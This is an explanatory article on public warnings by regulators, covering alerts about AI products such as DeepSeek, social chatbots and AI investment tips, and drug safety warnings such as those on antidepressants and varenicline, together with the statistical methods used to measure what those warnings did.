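# Public warnings by regulators about AI products

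## What a public warning is and what it is meant to do

A public warning is a statement in which a public authority tells people about a risk from a product without ordering anyone to do anything. Drug regulators, food safety agencies and consumer protection offices have issued warnings for decades, and researchers have measured what happened after many of them. More recently, data protection authorities, financial regulators and state attorneys general have begun to issue them about AI. Warnings are quick and cheap to issue and usually require less proof than an authority would need in court, which also makes them easy to misuse.

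In *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined statements that draw attention to an agency's action or policy and may hurt the parties they identify. ACUS accepted that agencies often need such publicity to warn of a danger to health or safety, or of serious economic harm, when no equally effective alternative is available. It objected to publicity that is wrong, misleading or excessive, or that serves no authorized purpose. It also noted that some agencies had made publicity their main method of enforcement, that few agencies had rules for it, and that courts almost never reviewed it effectively.

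### Warnings, fines, bans, recalls and labels

European authorities' responses to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 chatbot appeared in January 2025, show how a warning differs from a ban or a label. Luxembourg's data protection authority issued a warning by publishing advice about the risks of using R1. The advice did not require DeepSeek to pay anything, and residents could legally ignore it. Italy went further and banned the app, blocking it while officials investigated what data it collected and where the data went (Euronews, 2025). Later, a different Italian body got DeepSeek to add a label, a permanent notice under the chat window that the company itself shows users each time they open the product.

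A fine takes money from the company and need not reach users. A recall takes a product back from its buyers for repair or refund, which works better for physical products such as treadmills than for chatbots. The closest equivalent for software is withdrawing a version or forcing an update.

The categories do overlap. *Publicity, punishment and protection* (Cartwright, 2012) describes how Britain's former Financial Services Authority could publicly censure a firm instead of fining it, and generally did so in less serious cases. Cartwright thinks bad publicity can hurt a firm badly, but the regulator also announced its fines by press release, so a fined firm got the publicity as well. This partly explains why censure was used for the less serious cases. Censure also differs from a public warning because it punishes a breach, whereas a warning may come before anyone has established one.

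### The forms a warning takes

A **general alert** covers a type of product without naming a company. A **named warning** identifies the product or its maker. In a **published evaluation**, a public body releases test results for identified products, as the US government has done for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. An authority can also announce that it has opened an **investigation**, which many readers will take as a warning even if the authority did not intend one.

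Luxembourg's advice is clearly a warning about a named product. *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025), from the country's data protection authority, CNPD, told people not to install the R1 model or its configuration files in any IT environment, never to type personal or confidential data into the online version, to make employees and other internet users aware of the risks, and to prefer AI tools that comply with European rules. CNPD's reasons were mostly about data sent to a company with no representative in the EU, against which Europeans would struggle to enforce their rights. The advice against installation does not fit those reasons well, because R1 is free to download and a copy running on a user's own machine does not need to send prompts to DeepSeek. A reader who followed only that advice could end up using the online service, where the privacy problem is worse.

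In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also polices consumer rights, announced an investigation into DeepSeek for failing to give users "sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible" warnings about hallucinations (false or invented output), according to Reuters' *Italy regulator probes DeepSeek over false information risks* (2025). The authority closed the case on 30 April 2026, along with parallel cases against the French company Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI, and made no finding of infringement (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). The companies committed to permanent disclaimers in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before purchase or registration. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations.

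The product changed, but it's hard to attribute the change to the publicity, because a legal proceeding was also putting pressure on DeepSeek. The company was publicly under suspicion for about ten months in a case that ended without a finding against it. Whether that was unfair depends on how clearly the original announcement separated an allegation from a conclusion, a distinction ACUS had asked agencies to make prominent.

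### Three general alerts about AI

On 21 May 2025 Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, warned parents about "social AI chatbots", which converse in the persona of a celebrity, a fictional character, a parent or a friend. The one-page tip sheet, the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Social AI Chatbots* (2025), names no company. The office asked parents to:

- teach children to think critically about what chatbots tell them, and that chatbots only seem human;
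- talk with children about which platforms they use and why;
- monitor use, stick to age restrictions, and turn on parental controls and internet filters;
- file a complaint with the office if they believe a chatbot is breaking the law.

The accompanying release, the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Phil Weiser alerts parents to dangers of social AI chatbots* (2025), cited a sharp rise in reports of children engaging in risky behavior, including self-harm, but gave no number. It reported no measured effect of the warning and no baseline for measuring one, such as the share of Colorado children who used these chatbots. The immediate aim was to raise awareness, though Weiser also promised enforcement if platforms were "crossing the line", according to KUNC's *Colorado AG warns parents about AI chatbots that can harm kids* (2025). By mid-2026 the office was collecting comments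 on rules under a state Chatbot Safety Act, so any later change in how companies behave could be due to that law rather than the warning.

In August 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published an alert called *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. It came with a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or would consider buying them. The FCA advised investors to make the final decision themselves, ask the AI for its sources and verify them, know that they have no safety net if a general-purpose chatbot's tip goes wrong, remember that past performance is no guide to future returns, and think long-term.

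The survey suggests which of these items could have told people something new. About 86% already understood that they should check an AI's sources. But 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% wrongly thought they could get compensation from the official schemes if AI advice failed them. The item about the lack of protection is therefore the most useful one to track. The FCA ran the survey on 24 July, before the alert, and the alert reports no follow-up. A second survey would be cheap, and if both samples behaved like random ones, a repeat with 666 people could detect a fall from 44% to about 38%, but not a much smaller one.

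The China Consumers Association published its alert on 25 August 2026. The association is not a regulator. It takes complaints and publishes advice but can't fine a company, so its statement is a general alert only in a loose sense. It advised consumers to treat general-purpose AI as a reference aid, as Gao (2026) reported for the state broadcaster in *中消协发布消费提示*. Before making decisions about prices, contract terms, after-sales service or legal liability, consumers should confirm AI output through the seller's official channels, the contract text, regulators or another authoritative source. The association had seen chatbots promise compensation without any basis, predict lawsuits with far too much certainty, and invent payments and case filings.

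The warning also advised developers to flag their systems' limits where money or legal rights are at stake, and to keep improving accuracy. It advised businesses that use AI for customer service to make its answers match their real prices and terms, offer a human agent, and not deny responsibility for an answer because an algorithm wrote it. Gao reported no measured effect of the warning, though complaint data could help measure one. The association counted 985,928 complaints of all kinds in the first half of 2026, and unreliable AI customer service was a common grievance, according to *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT).

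### Two routes to an effect

A warning may change what users do, for example by leading a parent to turn on a filter or an investor to check a chatbot's claim before buying. This requires people to hear the warning, understand it, believe it and have a practical way to act on it, and many warnings fail at one of these steps. Cartwright cites work by Devinney, Auger and Eckhardt, who found that consumers claim to care about the ethics of what they buy but that information about ethics did not seem to influence their choices. The finding concerns issues like labor conditions, where the buyer is not at risk, so it probably applies only partly to safety.

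Companies may also change the product to protect their name. Cartwright sets out the standard economic model: a purely profit-minded trader obeys the law when

$$pD > U$$

where *p* is the perceived chance of being caught and convicted, *D* the perceived cost if that happens, and *U* the perceived gain from breaking the rule. Suppose (with invented figures) that a violation earns £20,000, the chance of conviction is one in ten and the fine is £50,000. The expected cost is £5,000, and the trader breaks the rule. Add £300,000 in sales lost to bad publicity and the expected cost becomes £35,000, so the trader complies. Publicity works here by making *D* larger, which a regulator with low statutory fines can't do any other way.

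The evidence that companies think this way is decent but soft. In research for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, 89% of respondents agreed that the threat of adverse publicity was as important as any financial penalty. This reflects what traders told researchers working for an enforcer rather than how they were observed to behave. Fisse and Braithwaite studied 17 companies that had received serious bad publicity and found that it damaged their prestige in a way that fines could not. Cartwright notes, though, that those companies had been through media disasters, which are much more serious than an ordinary press release.

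**Specific deterrence** is a warning's effect on the company it names, and **general deterrence** is its effect on other companies that want to avoid being named next. A general alert names no company, so it has no specific deterrent effect. Any pressure it puts on companies comes from the suggestion that enforcement may follow, which is why Weiser's remark about platforms crossing the line matters more to them than the tip sheet does.

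### Ways to fail

A public warning can fail simply because nobody reacts to it. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people against using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can take over a user's email, files and online services, as PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* (2026) reported. The Dutch government repeated the advice in April. In a written answer to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026), State Secretary Aerdts urged great restraint and said not to run such agents on systems holding sensitive or confidential data. That same month OpenClaw claimed more than three million users worldwide, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). The worldwide total doesn't show that the Dutch warning failed, because it doesn't measure how Dutch users responded,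 including whether they moved their agents off the machines that hold their private data, as the government had asked.

People can also overreact to a warning. **Substitution harm** is the harm that comes from what they give up or switch to afterward. In the FCA's survey, 56% of these young investors trusted AI tools and 29% trusted social media influencers, so an alert that simply scared them off chatbots could have sent some of them to influencers. The FCA told people how to use AI more carefully, and its director of consumer investments said that AI can help with research. Luxembourg's authority at least told people what sort of tool to use instead.

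Cartwright worries that if firms expect regulators to publicize everything, they will stop volunteering evidence of their own mistakes. Van Erp, whom he cites, warns that firms may become defiant if the stigma seems out of proportion.

A third kind of failure is the false alarm, in which the risk is absent or overstated, or comes from a different product. A false alarm can do great harm to the wrongly named company, and nobody can set the size of that harm in advance. Cartwright quotes the law professor John Coffee, who called adverse publicity "something of a loose cannon" because, unlike a fine, its impact depends on how the press and the public react. ACUS wanted agencies to publish corrections in the same way as the original warnings, as nearly as feasible.

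Finally, a court may find that the authority had no legal power to issue the warning, got its facts wrong, or treated the company unfairly. ACUS proposed two protections that still come up in these disputes. One is advance notice, which lets the company see the statement and prepare its answer before publication. The other is a chance, where feasible, to avoid publicity by stopping the practice, if stopping at once would remove the danger. Both take time, which is a real objection when the danger is immediate.

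### Measuring what a warning did

Researchers can't randomly assign who hears a national warning, so they usually study its effect with an **interrupted time series**. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls this arguably the "next best" approach. The researcher takes a regular count, such as monthly prescriptions, fits the trend before the warning, and checks whether later counts depart from it.

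This matters because trends fool people. Imagine a drug whose sales were already falling by 10 prescriptions a month. Average sales in the year after a warning will be 120 a month lower than in the year before, even if not one doctor read it. The standard model separates the two:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 W_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) W_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the count in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the warning, and $W_t$ is 0 before the warning and 1 from then on. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the existing trend, $\beta_2$ is any sudden jump at the warning, and $\beta_3$ is any change in the slope afterwards. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) stress deciding before the analysis what shape of effect to expect. Researchers often skip this step, which makes it easy to try several shapes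 and keep the flattering one. The paper also cautions that neighboring months tend to resemble each other, so a naive calculation can make the result look more certain than it is.

The method can mistake the effect of something else that happened at about the same time, such as a news story, a cheaper rival or a new law, for the effect of the warning. A **comparison group**, meaning a similar series that the warning did not touch, helps with this. *Are We in Control?*, a 2026 simulation study, explains that the comparison series gives the researcher a real-world reference, so they no longer have to rely only on the old trend to guess what would have happened without the warning. Researchers can also compare two different warnings. In July 2011, regulators in both Australia and the UK linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, but the Australian regulator pointed to higher risk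 in men and the British one advised care with elderly patients. *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* (Kemp‐Casey, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) used that difference to test whether the content of each advisory was reflected in which patients stopped getting the drug.

Cutoff rules give researchers another way to measure the effect of publicity. If an agency issues a press release only when a penalty reaches a fixed sum, companies just above and just below that sum should be much alike except for the publicity. A difference in their later behavior is therefore probably due to the press release. This result holds for cases near the cutoff and may not hold for the worst offenders.

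All of these designs can show that use fell, but a fall in use doesn't by itself show that people are safer. Suppose a product has 100,000 users and seriously harms 2 in every 10,000, or 20 people. If a warning persuades 30,000 of them to switch to something that harms 3 in 10,000, use falls by 30% but the number of people harmed rises to 23, with 14 among the remaining users and 9 among those who switched. This calculation assumes that all users faced the same risk to begin with. If the cautious people leave and the vulnerable ones stay, the fall in use protects even fewer people than it seems to. Researchers therefore need to track use of the alternatives too, as *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia* did for two related diabetes drugs, and to count injuries wherever possible.

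Injuries from AI products are hard to count, and complaints are a poor substitute. Colorado, for example, asked parents in its alert to report chatbots they believed were breaking the law. A rise in complaints afterwards could mean that more children were harmed or that parents were responding to the alert.

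## Drug warnings: antidepressants for young people, and four comparisons

Health systems record nearly every prescription they pay for, so researchers can compare what doctors prescribed before and after a drug warning. The most disputed case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warning that antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. The FDA issued it as a **boxed warning**, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Manufacturers are legally required to print the box, but doctors and patients are free to ignore it, as with any other public warning.

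### The evidence behind the antidepressant warning

In October 2002 the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a documentary in which reporters claimed that paroxetine, a common antidepressant, could lead some people to harm themselves. About 4.5 million people watched it, according to a 2026 Cato Institute article by Khan and colleagues, who want the boxed warning removed. The FDA asked the manufacturer for its trial data, and later asked the makers of other antidepressants prescribed to children for theirs. In October 2003, before it had finished analyzing the data, the FDA issued a public advisory about a possible risk.

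The analysis pooled 24 short, placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, or one extra case for every 50 treated. No one in the trials died by suicide. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026) report in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* that the relative risk was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). All three used to work at the FDA, and Hammad led the original analysis. Khan and colleagues describe the data as inconclusive and not statistically significant. That is wrong for the children's trials, because a relative risk of 1 would mean no difference and the whole interval lies above 1.

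The trials had weaknesses, however. Pies (2026) notes in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that companies usually exclude actively suicidal patients from such trials, so the participants were probably at lower risk than the patients doctors see. The FDA also counted suicidal thoughts and attempts together, and Pies cites a meta-analysis of over 70 studies in which suicidal thoughts predicted later suicide poorly. John Campo, a child psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, told The Hospitalist that the trials relied on side effects that people happened to report. A 2007 meta-analysis led by Jeffrey Bridge put the difference at about 0.7 percentage points, or one extra case in roughly 140 patients, which was statistically significant. The risk looks real but small, and the trials can't show whether it extends to deaths.

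An FDA advisory committee recommended a boxed warning in September 2004. The FDA ordered it the next month, and it took effect in early 2005. The first version stated that researchers had established a causal role for antidepressants in suicidality. The FDA then dropped that sentence, referred instead to an increased risk in "short-term studies", and gave manufacturers a new deadline, according to Pink Sheet's *Revised Antidepressant Labeling Drops Language On Suicide Causality*.

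The FDA next asked for the adult data, which came to 372 trials with 99,231 participants. Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times higher on an antidepressant than on a placebo. Stone and colleagues report no net effect at ages 25 to 64 and a protective effect from 65 on. There were five extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behavior per thousand people aged 18 to 24, and six fewer per thousand among those 65 and older, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. In 2007 the FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults up to 24.

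The FDA wanted doctors to keep prescribing antidepressants where it made sense and to watch young patients more closely. Stone and colleagues explain that doctors might need a warning because, if a teenager gets worse in the first weeks of treatment, a doctor would naturally conclude that the drug isn't working yet and raise the dose. That could be dangerous if the drug is causing the change.

### What happened to care

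In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies and kept the 11 that met their design criteria for reducing bias. Those 11 measured abrupt changes in trends, according to the medical news site MDedge, which makes them similar to the interrupted time series described earlier. After the warnings, doctor visits for depression fell by 20–40% and antidepressant use by 20–50%, The Hospitalist reported. Primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases of depression in children, after years of rising diagnoses.

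The FDA's sole aim was to get doctors to monitor patients more closely. Only one of the 11 studies measured whether they did, and it found no increase, which is very little evidence after two decades.

Doctors might have cut back on treatment without monitoring more because monitoring takes extra appointments and phone calls, which a worried doctor could avoid by not prescribing. Khan and colleagues also suggest a legal motive. If a patient on an antidepressant dies, a lawyer can cite the boxed warning against the doctor, while a doctor who didn't prescribe can cite it in defense. Khan and colleagues don't measure the effect of this motive, but it would explain the fall in diagnoses as well as prescriptions, since a doctor who never records depression never has to justify how they treated it.

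### Whether the warning led to more suicides

Soumerai and colleagues also report that after care fell, suicide deaths rose markedly, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they use as a proxy for suicide attempts. Khan and colleagues count 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. If the claim is right, this is **substitution harm** on a large scale, because young people lost a treatment that would have kept some of them alive.

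In 2014 the *BMJ* published letters criticizing the poisoning measure in an earlier study by Lu, Soumerai and others. One was titled *Proxy for suicide attempts was inappropriate*. According to a blog post from The BMJ, Barber, Azrael and Miller saw no increase in attempts or deaths among young people after the warnings. The poisoning measure misses attempts by other methods and includes accidents. It also depends on which drugs people have at home. Fewer antidepressants should mean fewer antidepressant poisonings, which would make a rise more striking. But if doctors prescribed more of some other psychiatric drug, poisonings could rise with no change in suicidal behavior.

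Lu, Simon and Soumerai answered in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum* that they had used poisonings to measure suicide attempts because the better measure, the codes hospitals can use to record the cause of an injury, was unreliable. How often hospitals used the codes varied between health systems and over time, so a change in coding habits could have looked like a change in suicide attempts. This is a good reason to avoid the codes, but it doesn't make poisonings a good measure.

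Suicide deaths can be counted without a proxy, and the critics' main argument about them concerns timing. Stone and colleagues report that prescribing to young people fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007. Over the same period, suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30% among girls aged 15 to 19. Among boys in the same age groups, they fell by 29% and 13%.

Those percentages overstate the decline because they start from 2004, when the suicide rate was unusually high. With the 2004 rate set at 1.00, the paper's table shows that the rate for girls aged 10 to 14 was 0.57 in 2003 and 0.54 in 2007, a fall of about 5%. For girls aged 15 to 19, the fall over the same years was about 8%. Suicide among girls still didn't rise while prescribing was falling, which is a serious problem for the theory.

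The same spike in youth suicides also misled the other side. A widely cited 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues presented it alongside a fall in prescriptions, but suicides rose in 2004 and prescriptions did not fall until 2005.

The later figures are even harder to attribute to the warning. Prescribing to young people was back at its 2004 level by 2011. Suicide among girls began rising steeply in 2013–14, and between 2016 and 2022 antidepressant prescriptions for those aged 12 to 17 grew by 43%. Prescribing followed similar paths for boys and girls, yet boys' suicide rates have fallen about 30% from their peak while the rate for girls aged 10 to 14 has kept rising. One counterargument is that prescribing had returned to its old level but not its old trend, so more young people might have been treated by 2011 without the warning. That is reasonable for the first few years, but by 2014 it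 requires extending the earlier trend through a decade in which much else changed for teenagers, which makes the estimate unreliable.

Cuts in drug marketing may also have reduced prescribing. In 2005 prescribing fell in every age group up to 54, although the boxed warning was then about children. Soumerai and colleagues looked for such a fall among adults as a possible spillover from the warnings. Stone and colleagues think it reflects marketing, because popular brands were losing their patents and drug companies cut promotion by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. Both the warnings and the marketing cuts could have contributed. Marketing is a weaker explanation for the fall in new diagnoses among children, although advertising also prompts people to see a doctor, so cutting it could have reduced diagnoses too.

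It is also unclear how many deaths prescribing could have prevented. Stone and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 30% of people who die by suicide had contact with mental health services in the year before. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019) mention in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* that only 2% of young people who died by suicide were taking an antidepressant at the time. This could mean that more of them needed treatment, or that most had no contact with a prescriber whom a warning could have deterred.

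The two camps also disagree about method. In a 2020 letter, Spielmans and colleagues rejected the claim that the warnings had caused suicides and argued that placebo-controlled trials are a better test of whether a drug causes suicidality. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues replied in *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"* that before-and-after designs are essential for studying national policies. They are right about that, since trials can test the effects of the drug but not of the warning. But a time series can't isolate the warning's effect when a television documentary, lawsuits and a marketing slump occurred in the same few years.

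Neither side is neutral. Soumerai and Lu helped write several of the studies that attribute harm to the warning, and Stone and colleagues are defending an analysis that two of them published and a policy of their former employer. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the committee behind the boxed warning, has sided with its defenders. In a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans and colleagues' fuller defense of the warning, Goodman and Storch (2020) praised their critique but noted that the data on both sides are mostly correlational.

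The fall in care looks real, and the warning and the publicity around it probably caused much of the decline. The decline may have raised youth suicide in the early years, but the case for the later years is weak. Few people have studied whether the warning prevented harm, and nobody has shown that it did.

### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

The FDA does not appear to have changed the youth warning in 2025 or 2026, or to have ruled on the calls to remove it. Its recent activity on antidepressants has been about pregnancy. In July 2025 its commissioner, Martin Makary, convened a panel of outside experts, most of them critical of the drugs' use in pregnant women. BioPharma Dive reported that the meeting ended with no consensus and no announced action. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) told Public Citizen, a consumer group, that it hadn't yet resolved a petition for stronger pregnancy warnings.

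The FDA does withdraw warnings. In January 2026 it asked the makers of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to delete statements about suicidal thoughts because it had found no increased risk (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs*). It has also removed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on six menopausal hormone products. Antidepressants are a harder case because the FDA's own trial analysis supports the warning. Anyone who wants it removed has to argue that an accurate warning does more harm than good, an argument regulators are much less used to accepting.

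On 15 October 2026 the MHRA (2026), the UK medicines regulator, announced more prominent warnings for antidepressants, with a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in the leaflets and a patient card in or on the packet. Its safety chief said the aim was "not to discourage use" and urged patients not to stop their medicine without talking to a professional. The American boxed warning was not meant to discourage treatment either. A monthly count of new prescriptions by age, compared with the trend before October 2026, would give the MHRA an early sign of whether Britain is repeating the American experience.

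From 2027 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) will require a signed consent form from veterans under 30 who start an antidepressant, according to Psychiatric Times' *VA Expands Informed Consent Requirements for Psychotropic Medications Starting in 2027* (2026). This adds a step to each new prescription, and the VA's experience with another drug suggests that such steps can matter a great deal.

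### Varenicline: a large fall and a late reversal

The FDA approved varenicline, a stop-smoking drug sold as Chantix, in May 2006. The 4,690 patients in its trials had shown no sign of serious psychiatric harm, but reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behavior emerged once the drug was widely used. The FDA issued a first communication in November 2007, an advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009.

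Desai and colleagues used an interrupted time series to study two sets of American prescriptions. In the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the VA's hospital system, the number of patients getting varenicline each quarter fell from 32,581 to 10,182 within a year of the 2008 advisory, a drop of 68.7%. In Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38.0%, from 109,308 to 67,761. Most of the decline came before the FDA added the boxed warning. In the year after that, VHA use fell by a further 18.5%, and by early 2014 it had reached a low of 5,990 patients a quarter.

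The difference between the two systems probably comes from the VHA's additional measures. After newspaper stories about a trial that gave varenicline to veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, Congress held a hearing whose title called varenicline a "suicide-inducing drug". The VHA also repeatedly warned its doctors about the drug and required them to assess each veteran's suicide risk before prescribing it. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effects of those measures from the effects of the FDA's warnings, so the 38% in Medicaid is a better guide to what a drug warning can do without extra rules.

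The FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning on 16 December 2016, after a randomized trial. EAGLES, published that June, compared varenicline with the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches and a placebo in smokers with and without psychiatric disorders. Varenicline did not significantly increase psychiatric side effects compared with the patch or the placebo. On that evidence, the warning had been a false alarm, and it had stood for about nine years.

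Many smokers seem to have switched. In the year when the VHA lost about 22,400 quarterly varenicline users, it gained about 17,900 users of nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. These needn't be the same people, but if they were, roughly four in five moved to a treatment that works less well. Desai and colleagues estimated the cost by assuming that VHA use would have stayed at its 2008 rate until 2016:

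$$411{,}712 \text{ missed treatments} \times 4.99\% \approx 20{,}544 \text{ smokers who did not quit}$$

From this they projected 454 deaths. They call the figure speculative because the death rates came from patients outside the VHA. It may also count some people more than once, because the underlying data list patients again in every quarter they received the drug. It is much more certain that the effect was harmful than how large it was.

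### Fluoroquinolones: a drug already in decline

Fluoroquinolones are broad-spectrum antibiotics that can cause lasting damage to nerves, muscles and joints. In August 2013 the FDA warned of irreversible nerve damage. In 2016 it strengthened the boxed warning and advised doctors to limit the drugs' use in sinusitis, bronchitis and simple urinary infections, because the risks for those patients generally outweighed the benefits.

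Sankar, Swanson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings*, followed 1.2 million older and disabled Americans on Medicare through 2.7 million visits for these conditions between 2011 and 2017. They checked whether each patient filled a fluoroquinolone prescription within a week of the visit. The share who did averaged 7.4% between the two warnings and 5.4% after the second. (For the first period the paper prints 0.2%, apparently a misprint for about 10.2%, which is the average that fits the standard deviation beside it.)

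Prescribing was already falling by 0.18 percentage points a month before the first warning, so the difference between those averages doesn't show that the warnings worked well. After 2013 the decline slowed, and prescribing was 3.4 points higher than the old trend predicted. After 2016 prescribing immediately dropped by 0.77 points, and then the decline slowed again.

This does not show that the warning increased prescribing. If about 10% of patients get a drug and the share falls by 0.18 percentage points every month, it reaches zero in less than five years, before the study ended. A real decline has to level off before then, so almost any later figure will look too high against a straight-line forecast. A more cautious reading is that the 2013 warning had no visible benefit and the 2016 one produced a small drop. Other researchers disagree even about that. Sankar and colleagues cite some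 who found no substantial change after 2016, and others who found steady falls among hospital inpatients.

### Flutamide: a warning with a block attached

Flutamide is a prostate cancer drug that some doctors prescribe to women for acne or unwanted hair, although it can damage the liver and no regulator has approved it for them. In April 2017 the Spanish medicines agency warned against this use. A month later the health service in Galicia, a region of 2.7 million people, suspended all women's active electronic prescriptions for flutamide and sent the prescribing doctors a notice with a link to the warning. Doctors could override the block and renew the prescription.

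Vázquez-Mourelle, Carracedo-Martínez and Figueiras (2020) measured the result in *Impact of a health alert and its implementation on flutamide prescriptions*. Use among women fell at once, by 49% according to the abstract and 34% according to the results section. Use among men, whom the warning did not cover, did not change significantly. The men make a good comparison group, because a shortage or a price change would have affected both sexes. The numbers are very small, however. Vázquez-Mourelle and colleagues estimate that the system sent about 30 notices to doctors, who overrode 13 of them.

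The study attributes most of the drop in use to the block, because use did not fall significantly in private medicine, where there was a warning but no block. But the confidence interval for private use runs from a large fall to a modest rise, which is wide enough to include the whole drop seen among women in the public system. The private figures also combine men and women. The block may well have mattered more than the warning, but this study can't establish that.

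### Paracetamol: a claim from the White House

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told a White House briefing that taking paracetamol (acetaminophen, or Tylenol, in the United States) in pregnancy was linked to a greatly increased risk of autism. He advised pregnant women to use it only if they couldn't "tough it out". At the same briefing, which the head of the FDA attended, officials promoted leucovorin, a folate-based drug, as a treatment for autism. No new trial evidence supported either claim. Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* (2026) reported that the strongest study of the question, which followed nearly 2.5 million Swedish children and compared siblings, had found no link.

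Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett measured the response for the *Lancet* using weekly records from more than 1,600 US hospitals and 37,000 clinics. They compared doctors' orders with forecasts based on earlier patterns. Emergency-room orders of paracetamol for pregnant patients were about 10% below the forecast overall, 16% below it in the first month and 20% below it in the third week, the largest drop, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns*. Outpatient prescriptions of leucovorin for children aged 5 to 17 rose by about 71% overall and 93% in the first month.

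The study included 88,857 pregnant patients and 853,216 who were not pregnant. Orders for the second group did not change, so a general shift in how emergency rooms treat pain is an unlikely explanation. The records don't show whether patients refused the drug or doctors stopped offering it.

The data run to early December, about eleven weeks after the briefing. If the first four weeks averaged 16% below the forecast and the whole period averaged 10% below, the remaining weeks must have averaged roughly 7% below, so the drop had partly reversed within three months. By the same arithmetic, leucovorin averaged nearly 60% above its forecast in the later weeks, so the effect of the promotion faded more slowly than the effect of the warning. Parents of autistic children may have been looking for a treatment and had a continuing reason to ask for it, while each pregnant patient in an emergency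 room faced the choice once.

The effect on health is unknown. Untreated fever in pregnancy raises the risk of miscarriage, birth defects and premature birth, and the obvious replacements for paracetamol are worse, since doctors avoid ibuprofen in pregnancy and opioids carry a risk of addiction. Faust and Barnett did not measure which of these patients got another treatment and which got none. Their records also leave out the paracetamol that people buy in shops and take at home, where most of the effect probably occurred.

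### How responses fade

A response can last weeks or years, which seems to depend on whether anything keeps reminding people. Doctors see a drug's label every time they look it up. In the VHA, varenicline use reached its low in early 2014, six years after the 2008 advisory. It began to recover while the box was still on the label, and rose faster after EAGLES was published. By the end of 2018 the VHA had 18,909 quarterly users, 58% of its earlier peak. Use in Medicaid passed its 2008 peak even before the FDA removed the box, though many states had expanded eligibility from 2014.

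The clearest evidence comes from Valencia, a Spanish region of five million people, where doctors were prescribing a fast-acting form of the opioid fentanyl to patients without cancer, a use regulators had not approved. In *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl*, García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) tracked weekly prescriptions over a period that included two audits and a warning letter. At first doctors wrote about 1,790 prescriptions a week for non-cancer pain, and the number was rising by nearly five a week.

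In January 2016 pharmacists began a ten-week review, contacting doctors about individual patients. Weekly prescriptions dropped by 193 immediately and then fell by about two a week. In October 2017 they ran a second review that added forms and required the patient's consent, and prescriptions fell by 25 a week. The second review ended after six weeks. In February 2018 the national medicines agency sent a letter reminding every prescriber of the approved uses, and the trend turned upward, by about two prescriptions a week.

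The letter almost certainly didn't cause the rise. García-Sempere and colleagues think that prescribing was rebounding after the review ended, and that the letter was too weak to stop it. The regional health service had only passed it on by post or email, and other research had already shown that this is a poor way to change what doctors prescribe.

### Why the responses differed

The strength of the evidence had little to do with how far use fell. Varenicline prescriptions fell by more than a third because of scattered reports with no control group. The paracetamol claim changed thousands of medical decisions within a few weeks without any new data. The fluoroquinolone warnings were based on numerous reports of serious harm, yet doctors barely changed their prescribing. Fear and publicity are a more likely explanation, since suicide and autism frighten people and Congress or the White House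 was involved in two of these cases, but five drugs are too few to test this. Evidence matters more for whether the change does any good, because stronger evidence makes it more likely that people are giving up a danger rather than a useful treatment.

Doctors can check a drug warning and explain it to patients, which can soften or strengthen its effect. They are blamed if a patient is harmed while taking a suspect drug, but seldom if an untreated patient is harmed, which pushes them toward caution. Their response also varies by field. After the 2016 fluoroquinolone warning, the immediate drop in prescribing was 1.3 percentage points larger among primary care doctors than among others. AI chatbots have no prescriber, so warnings reach users directly or through the news. Users can stop or switch in a minute, with no one to tell them if the alternative is worse. These differences are a reason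 not to apply the percentages from drug warnings to warnings about AI.

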